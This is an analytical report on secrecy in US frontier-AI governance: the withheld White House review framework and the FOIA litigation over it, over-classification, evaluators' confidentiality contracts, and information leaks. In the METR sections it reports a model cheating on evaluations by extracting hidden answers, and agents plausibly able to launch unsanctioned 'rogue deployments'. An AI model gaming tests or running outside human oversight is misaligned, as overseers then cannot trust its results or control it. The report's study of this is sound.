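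Officials may have had a good reason that they could not make public, such as intelligence that a foreign group was trying to get access. The administration's dispute with Anthropic may also have influenced the controls, though no public evidence shows that it did. The two had been in open conflict since February, and the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The 2009 order forbids classifying information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials respected that limit because they have seen neither the finding nor a summary of it.

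It would have helped to state briefly which general ability caused concern, how the two models compared with others already on sale, and whether testers had the safeguards switched on. CAISI's GLM-5.2 document gives all of this for several American models. But it came out 17 days after the government lifted the controls, and the Anthropic models in its results table are Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, not the two the government had restricted.

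## The unpublished US framework and the cost of over-classification

The June order that called for a classified cyber benchmark also directed agencies to write a voluntary framework for how developers and the government would work together on reviews. The order does not make the framework secret, but the White House has not released it. A lawsuit has since forced the White House to give its legal reasons for withholding it.

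### Who has read the framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had met the deadline for the framework, but it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

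Staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that even some attendees felt they had learned little about how the framework would work, and that officials told them open-weight models were exempt for now but might not stay so.

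In October the public still did not know which models the framework covered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

### The request and the lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions, and an agency that relies on one must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse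 for software flaws. It also asked for the names of the companies involved in both schemes and the legal authority for each.

The group asked the agencies to expedite its requests, which gave them ten days to decide whether to do so. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), by the lawyer who sent the requests, describes the replies. ONCD answered on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. The other two had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

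Such slow replies are not unusual, so they are weak evidence that officials were hiding something. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people filed a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within two weeks the government produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The group then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*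 reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September. On 30 October ONCD, writing for all four defendants, refused to release any of the records it had found.

ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the records, which total 60 pages.

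| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Although every page it lists is secret, the index shows that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The first message is from the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It listed nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request covered them. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

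### What each exemption covers

**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. El-Mallawany told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The 2009 order on national security secrets lets an agency classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. A judge could therefore ask when the government classified the framework and who decided. If only a few lines are classified, such as a reference to the secret threshold, the government would normally have to release the rest. ONCD maintains that it cannot separate out any part for release.

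The claim is stranger for the 28 messages, because classified information may go only to cleared people over approved systems. Either the AI companies received the messages that way, or the government classified them after sending them by ordinary means.

**Exemption 3** applies when another statute requires secrecy, and ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act protects cyberattack data and defensive measures that companies share under it, which doesn't obviously include rules the government wrote itself or a list of approved customers. Even if the Act lapsed on 30 September as scheduled, information companies had already shared under it would stay protected.

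**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. ONCD said that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, so Exemption 4 is probably its best argument for withholding their names. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of partners or the kinds of organisation the government approved.

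**Exemption 5** protects internal government communications that a court would not make an agency hand over in a lawsuit. ONCD cites three grounds: presidential communications, lawyers' advice and officials' deliberations before a decision. The draft order is a typical deliberative record. The exemption fits the framework less easily, because the White House has called the framework complete and has shown it to companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat communications with outside groups pursuing their own interests as internal. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this are "textbook public records" and that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. His claim may be too sweeping, since the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. But the government would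 still have to explain why that privilege applies after the meeting with Meta and Nvidia.

### "Grave damage"

According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches none of the three formal tests, though it is close to the Top Secret test, which requires "exceptionally grave damage".

ONCD may have been paraphrasing the Top Secret test or writing loosely. The wording of a letter doesn't decide whether a classification is valid, but the level has practical effects. Anyone at an AI company who read a Top Secret framework would need a Top Secret clearance, and the company would need an approved place to store the document. Those requirements are hard to reconcile with a briefing for a varied group of companies, some of them small. Outsiders cannot check the level because the marking is on the withheld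 document.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The distinction resembles the one between test items and study design in an uplift trial. Readers would learn almost nothing about attacking a network from a description of how developers apply for review, who conducts it and how to dispute the outcome.

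Chilson's distinction is less clear for the trusted partners. Publishing their names would show attackers who has access to a powerful model, which the companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing feared. Officials could keep the names private and still publish the criteria for choosing the partners, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

The administration has given little public explanation for the secrecy. Mitchell reported two defences of it, that it protects national security and that the document is still changing. The second is weak, because agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them, as the Commerce Department's standards institute was doing in November with its guide to uplift studies. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* offers a stronger version of the security argument, that a published framework would show sophisticated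 adversaries what reviewers check and what they miss. The article answers, much as Chilson does, that the government can publish the parameters of a review without its test contents.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations wrote to the president asking for the framework to be published. The coalition included conservative and libertarian groups such as Americans for Prosperity, as well as Public Citizen and Common Cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own regulator.

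A company that knows the rules can plan its testing and release dates around them, while its competitors have to guess. The Next Web, citing Semafor, reports that the preview generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, but Forlini's sources say several smaller companies attended. The exemption for open-weight models also limits the immediate disadvantage to many open developers. The drafting process is better evidence of unequal access, because three of the largest developers commented on rules that most of their competitors cannot read.

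In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under the framework, the government imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The argument depends on companies reading that action as a threat, which is plausible but hard to prove. If the framework were public, outsiders could at least see what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

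### How much secrecy is unnecessary

People who have run the US classification system have long said that it keeps too much secret, and several have guessed how much. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, said that about half of classified information was over-classified. J. William Leonard, who then directed the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), thought the share was even higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read for the inquiry should not have been classified. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, estimated that only about a tenth of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets.

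These numbers are impressions, since none of the four drew a sample of documents. Kean mostly saw papers about a plot that had already happened, so some of the original reasons for secrecy no longer applied. The four also mean different things by over-classification. Some of the material may have deserved a lower classification level, while some needed no protection.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 111 classified documents from the office of the defence secretary and questioned the classification of 29 of them (26%). It had not chosen the documents at random, so the figure cannot be generalised to the whole government. It is still the most careful of these estimates, and it is well below the officials' guesses.

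A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 1970 that the government could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90% by classifying less of it and for shorter periods. It also thought that such information was unlikely to stay secret for five years and that others might well learn it within one. An AI finding may become outdated even sooner as other developers catch up, long before the 2009 order's ten-year default ends.

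The appeals record is another kind of evidence. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of senior officials from agencies including the Defense, State and Justice departments, hears appeals from people whose declassification requests an agency has refused. In its first two decades, starting in 1996, it released all or part of roughly seven in ten documents it decided on.

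That rate doesn't mean that seven in ten secrets are unjustified, because people appeal over documents they have some hope of getting, many of them decades old, and a partial release may add only a few sentences. But the agencies had already reviewed this material, usually twice, and refused to release it, and officials who handle secrets themselves then disagreed. These appeals show that a second review by a different agency often changes the answer. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors of the classified AI benchmark is based on the same idea.

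### What it costs

ISOO estimated that the government spent $11.4 billion on classification in 2011 and $18.4 billion in 2017, before it stopped publishing the figures. The money pays for vetting staff, guarding buildings and securing computer systems, among other things. Multiplying these totals by an estimated rate of over-classification would overstate the waste, because most of the cost would remain if an agency kept half as many secrets in the same guarded building.

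Two commissions looked at the less visible harms. The first, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose rules are usually hidden from the people they affect. It found that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. The commission wanted Congress to put the classification system into law and require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying information. Congress did not do that, though in 2000 it created the Public Interest Declassification Board. The 2026 framework closely fits Moynihan's description, because it effectively acts as regulation and most of the people it affects cannot read it.

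The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that security rules encouraged over-classification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew. In one of its examples, from August 2001, an FBI analyst told an agent on a criminal case that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, partly because of handling caveats on National Security Agency reports. The commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. Mihdhar helped hijack an aircraft two weeks later. The agent might not have found him in time, and the case is about confusing restrictions more than excessive ones. But when staff find a rule hard to interpret, they usually choose not to share, so the rule has much the same effect as a stricter one. Someone handling an AI finding that carries a classification level, a foreign-release caveat and a company's contract terms would be in a similar position.

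### Why officials over-classify

The 9/11 Commission pointed out that officials risk punishment for sharing information and get few rewards for it, while nobody has to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much.

Suppose the chance that releasing a document causes harm is *p*, the size of the harm is *H* and the public benefit of release is *B*. The public is better off with secrecy only if *pH* > *B*. The official who decides faces a personal penalty *L* if the release goes wrong and gets a personal benefit *b* if it goes well, so the official will classify whenever *pL* > *b*. If *b* is zero, the official will classify at any risk, even when *p* = 0.001, *H* = 1,000 and *B* = 20, which makes the expected harm to the public 1 and the benefit 20.

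Copying makes this worse, because most classification decisions carry forward markings from an earlier document or follow a guide. ISOO counted almost 50 million such decisions in 2017. If the first official marks an AI test method as secret without good reason, everyone who summarises it has to mark the summary secret too. Secrecy also gives an office control over a subject, which may matter when agencies are competing over it, as they reportedly were over AI testing in June.

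The 2009 order includes rules meant to counter these incentives. Besides the bans on classifying information to hide crimes, spare people embarrassment or restrain competition, it also forbids classifying it to conceal inefficiency or administrative error, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. Officials who knowingly or negligently break these rules can be reprimanded, suspended or dismissed.

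The bans are hard to enforce because an official can nearly always give a security reason too. In 2011 Leonard, by then retired, filed a complaint about a document that prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official. Leonard called it the most deliberate case of improper classification he had seen. His successor at ISOO rejected the complaint the following year. An AI company that suspects officials of classifying a test result to cover a mistake has little chance of getting them sanctioned, since even a former head of the oversight office failed with a document he had read.

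### How to challenge a marking

A person who lawfully holds classified information and believes in good faith that its status is wrong can challenge it. The order encourages and expects such challenges and forbids retaliation. The agency should answer within 60 days, and if it has not answered within 120, the challenger can take the case to ISCAP. Uncleared employees of an AI company cannot use this route, but it is the most useful one for a cleared engineer who thinks an assessment of the company's own model is marked too high, because the engineer has read the assessment and can say exactly what is wrong.

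Anyone, cleared or not, can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. The agency has a year to decide, and the requester can then appeal within the agency and after that to ISCAP, which can take years. The requester has to know enough about the document to describe it, which is difficult for an unannounced test report. The order also excludes records from the president's own staff and information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit, so the framework can't be reviewed this way while Protect Democracy's case continues.

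Someone whose FOIA request is denied can go to court, where a judge decides afresh whether the records may be withheld and may read them in private. Congress made the power to read them explicit in 1974, after the Supreme Court had refused to let judges review whether records were properly classified. Judges still usually defer to officials about harm to national security. *United States v. Reynolds*, a case about a 1948 air crash, shows the risk of deferring. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report from the widows of men killed in the crash, and the justices did not read the report first. When it became public decades later, it described the aircraft's poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the secret equipment on board. An appeals court later declined to call the government's original claim a fraud, because the report might still have helped an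 enemy at the time.

A judge could quickly settle much of the present dispute by reading the seven-page framework. Technical findings are harder for judges to assess. A judge may not know whether a paragraph about eliciting cyber skills from a model would help an attacker, and would have to rely on experts from the agency that wants the paragraph kept secret.

A holder of Controlled Unclassified Information who thinks the marking is wrong can challenge it with the agency that applied it and, if necessary, take the dispute to the National Archives. The markings that AI companies use have no equivalent process. A recipient who thinks a rival's AMBER label is unjustified can only ask the rival to change it, and a contract may forbid the recipient from telling anyone else about the disagreement.

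## Outside evaluators bound by confidentiality terms

Contracts also bind the outside testers the public relies on for a second opinion. A developer normally gives them an unreleased model only after they have agreed on what to keep secret, and it often insists on reading their report first.

### How an evaluator gets access

Anyone can test a model once it is publicly available, but testing it earlier requires the developer's help. METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone could download.

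Outside evaluators need more than early access to test a model well. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the British government's testers ask for a version of the model that does not refuse requests and the ability to switch off other safeguards. They also want to train the model further on particular tasks and talk regularly with the company's engineers. Without this access, testers cannot easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is only refusing to show it.

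In return, the evaluator usually accepts some or all of these terms:

- **Non-disclosure:** it keeps secret whatever the developer shares that is not already public.
- **Review before publication:** the developer reads the draft and may ask for removals or withhold approval. OpenAI describes this step as a "confidentiality and accuracy review".
- **Limits on reuse:** it may use the information only for agreed purposes. Some terms also restrict where its staff may work.

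Evaluators ask for secrecy too. The AI Security Institute wants companies to promise not to log its test prompts, because a company that kept them could train its next model to pass. It also wants to give companies enough detail to trust and act on its results without revealing its full testing method.

In February, METR (2026) described its strict rules for staff, which sort information into six levels. Only the researchers on a project can read an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, since a few denials would reveal which ones they do have. They also may not use private knowledge to comment on companies, or say in passing that no company has a model able to do some task. These precautions are sensible, but they restrict what the outsiders who know most about unreleased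 models can say about them.

### What METR could and could not publish

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Counting the attempts with cheating as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

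METR concluded that OpenAI's model was not far beyond others in software and research skills, relying partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone, and that both sides had informally understood the review to be a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

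Readers of such a report would not normally learn about a conclusion that the developer had blocked, so they have to trust METR's word that this did not happen. They have some reason to, because METR volunteered the warning and takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models. Sato, a METR staff member, was similarly open about an earlier report on GPT-5. The redactions in that report covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions.

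METR obtained better terms for a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its secrets could be made public. METR then wrote a joint public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

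METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is candid about the remaining limits:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left.
- METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It let companies remove other details that supported its claims.
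- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though regulators and customers might well want them.

The main conclusion was still uncomfortable for the companies. METR found that their AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these hard to shut down. The confidentiality terms probably limited the detail and comparisons available to readers more than they changed the overall verdict, but only METR and the companies can check.

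### The FrontierMath contract

Confidentiality terms can also cover who paid for a test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch's contract barred the group from saying so until around 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models.

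Epoch's staff later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But people who read about the benchmark in November could not know that one of the companies it would rank had paid for it and had access to most of the answers, and many of them trusted the December score less once they found out.

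In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The result shows why a second test mattered, though it doesn't prove that the earlier score was unfair. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a stronger setup, and the problem set had changed. Disclosing the funding would also have carried little risk, because a sponsor's name helps only the reader, unlike a method for eliciting dangerous advice, which can help an attacker.

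### What people who run uplift studies say

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about the practical side of uplift studies. They had approached 53 people, whom they found through published studies and then through recommendations. Seven interviewees worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another kind of organisation. Fourteen worked at US institutions, and ten had worked on only one uplift study.

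Interviewees complained that published accounts leave out methods. One said that it is often hard to tell from a developer's model report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. These details are seldom hazardous. Another interviewee said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power. A small team that needs a developer's model is in a weak position to insist on that right.

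Replication is difficult even when researchers know the method. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a public model began refusing more requests after an update. The team no longer had access to the earlier version, so it could not have repeated its own work. Developers could fix this by keeping a version available for the length of a study, possibly through a secure service, without publishing anything. Repeating a study on a new model is also expensive because researchers have to recruit new participants.

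Results are even harder to compare across studies because some give the comparison group only a search engine, while others allow human experts or other software. The same model could therefore show a large uplift in one study and a small one in another. People also get better at using AI, so repeating a study six months later may give a different result.

Making every study public would solve only some of these problems. Comparison groups would still differ and models would still change, but readers could see the differences and allow for them. The interviewees proposed modest changes: shared task libraries, advisory boards of scientific and security experts, and reports with different levels of detail for different audiences.

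### Does secrecy slow safety research?

Paskov and colleagues found that research teams repeatedly reinvent methods, partly because companies keep evaluations to themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot carry out many rigorous audits. The Active Site trial is an example of secrecy slowing research, because its correction depended on unpublished transcripts and was delayed.

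Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites reports that developers withhold details and demand very fast results. The AI Security Institute says that a light automated check takes one to two weeks including the report, while its deepest tests can take several weeks for the testing alone. A developer that allows ten days is in effect limiting the evaluator to a light check, whatever the contract says about publication.

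Confidentiality has not stopped evaluators from publishing criticism. METR used private material from Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. For another review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

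Evaluators can keep test items secret and still release their tools. The AI Security Institute keeps sensitive tests private but has publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run them. METR eventually publishes much of its methodology.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of confidentiality terms by comparing similar projects with and without them. Most of the evidence is testimony from evaluators who depend on developers for access, and it leaves out evaluators who refused the terms or whose work was never published. There is more evidence that secrecy makes results harder to interpret and build on than that it changes evaluators' conclusions.

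### The case for confidentiality

Published test questions can end up in later models' training data, so ISED recommends holding back part of every test set. Testers can then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. A higher score on the public part suggests that the model was trained on those questions.

A small private part can detect only gross contamination. Suppose a test has 300 questions and a model that has seen none of them can answer a quarter. With 50 private questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

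√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067,

so chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 percentage points at the usual 95% level. If half of the questions were private, the figure would fall to about 10 points. ISED says that evaluators still debate how much to hold back, and that only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially, since developers can also use published questions to generate similar training material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a group of governments that includes Canada, Britain and the United States, likewise recommends keeping questions or answers private.

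Developers also share more information when they expect evaluators to protect it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that clear access rules may make developers more comfortable opening sensitive systems. It suggests logging what evaluators look at and agreeing in advance how to respond to misuse. It also considers vetting and escorting evaluators, which would add cost and delay.

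An evaluator's access to private information is a good reason to keep particular facts secret but a weak reason to let the developer approve the evaluator's conclusions. In the spring pilot, METR had more direct access to private information than in its earlier work, and also more editorial independence. An evaluator can protect a company's training methods and still decide for itself whether to call the company's safeguards inadequate.

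Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what companies regard as vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the amount of computing power used on a model is commercially sensitive, but it also helps outsiders judge how capable the model may be.

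### Three sets of terms

ISED's guidance asks evaluators to state their purpose, method, model version, uncertainty and any conflict of interest, and to consider what readers could infer from the parts they publish. Had Epoch followed this guidance, it would have disclosed OpenAI's funding from the start. But the guidance is only advice, and an evaluator that has already signed a contract may not be free to follow it.

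The AI Security Institute's practices are mostly meant to prevent leaks. It divides its staff into groups with named lists and admits people on a need-to-know basis. It gives a code name to each main AI company and to each pre-release test. Before a model arrives, it also writes and reviews its method and a draft report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. This saves time and makes it harder to soften the analysis after seeing the results. The institute has not settled how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security, so a developer may sometimes not get the details.

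Evaluators have focused on independence. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for evaluators to have full editorial control. They said evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings, and that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them. They also asked evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation, and companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

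These conditions would rule out the FrontierMath arrangement, and probably the silent exit from METR's pilot. They work less well when an evaluator's dependence on a developer is unwritten. If a developer gives an evaluator free access and may withdraw it after a harsh report, no payment depends on the findings, but the evaluator has a similar reason to be careful about criticizing the developer.

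### The negotiations of autumn 2026

The forum's letter followed promises by several AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to two unnamed sources, the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

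Barring evaluators from working with several companies at once would limit leaks, but it would also strain a field with few qualified people. METR could compare four companies in its pilot because it worked with all of them.

Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions.

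OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether they hold up. That would help readers notice omissions by showing which claims nobody had checked.

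All of this still depends on companies agreeing to take part. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the organisations that pay for evaluations from those that carry them out. They also want evaluators to issue unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones, and to state in each finding what the review left out. State laws have only begun to strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so they will no longer be able to avoid outside review by declining to sign an agreement.

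## How restricted information leaks

Outside evaluators played no part in two of the best-documented recent leaks, although AI companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In 2023 a junior member of the Air National Guard with a valid clearance posted US intelligence documents in an online chat group. In 2026 Anthropic left an unpublished announcement of its strongest model where anyone who knew how to look could read it.

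### The Discord leak

Jack Teixeira was an airman first class, one of the lowest ranks, in the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod, where he maintained the computer networks that carry classified intelligence. Technicians can come across whatever passes through the systems they repair, so the Air Force gave him a Top Secret clearance in 2021, with access to intelligence from especially sensitive sources. He also had an account on JWICS, the network US agencies use for their most secret intelligence.

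From 2022 Teixeira shared what he read with a small group on Discord, a chat platform. He first typed out passages and later posted photos of printed documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Members of the group reposted some of the photos, and journalists noticed them in April 2023. The FBI arrested Teixeira within days. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

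The Air Force could check Teixeira's clearance and nondisclosure agreement in its files, but the person who holds a document is supposed to judge whether someone else needs to know its contents. That works when one official hands a paper to another. On a shared network, an analyst posts a report once and many users with the right clearance can open it, so in practice Teixeira judged his own need to know. Agencies had reason to share this widely after the 9/11 Commission criticized them for sharing too little.

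The Air Force inspector general found that Jack Teixeira's unit had made it easier for him to leak classified documents. Its leaders encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave technicians more secret detail than they needed, and made it harder for colleagues to notice when someone was reading material they had no need to see. On night shifts people sometimes worked alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

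In September 2022, colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence. A month later a supervisor told him to stop looking into it so deeply, and in January 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. According to the inspector general, some members of the unit knew most of this and deliberately didn't report all of it to security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. A full report could have ended the leak months earlier.

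The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* describes an inquiry that was separate from the criminal case and also covered organisations outside the wing. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, which other parts of the Air Force were still carrying out that December. The Pentagon also told its units to appoint officers to track Top Secret material and to plan for detecting phones and other devices in secure rooms.

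These measures make it easier to catch someone copying documents, but agencies still have to decide which technicians can open a given report. AI companies face the same decision about the engineers who run the servers that hold uplift transcripts. The AI Security Institute's named lists partly address this problem.

### Anthropic's leaks in 2026

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft of the announcement was in a public data store. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog.

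*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a leak from Anthropic's publishing system, where files that staff uploaded were public unless someone marked them private. Anyone with some technical knowledge could request a file without logging in. Anthropic blamed "human error", secured the system after *Fortune* alerted it, and said that the exposed drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Most of the files were leftover images and logos, but some concerned a private retreat for European chief executives and an employee's parental leave.

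The draft gave only the main conclusion of a capability finding. It described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Attackers who read it learned that such a model existed, but they got no test results or methods. Anthropic published far more itself in April, so the leak mostly took away its control over the timing. Five days after the first report, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) described a second accident, which exposed the code of Claude Code.

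Outsiders very probably reached the model itself, too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The account came from a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

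People who gain unauthorised access to a model can run their own tests on it, so they may learn more than they would from a leaked report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of such access through a vendor, and had no indication that the activity had spread further. The group involved reportedly still had access when the story was published, and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

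### Which leaks a marking can affect

Leaks happen in several ways, and a marking helps with only some of them.

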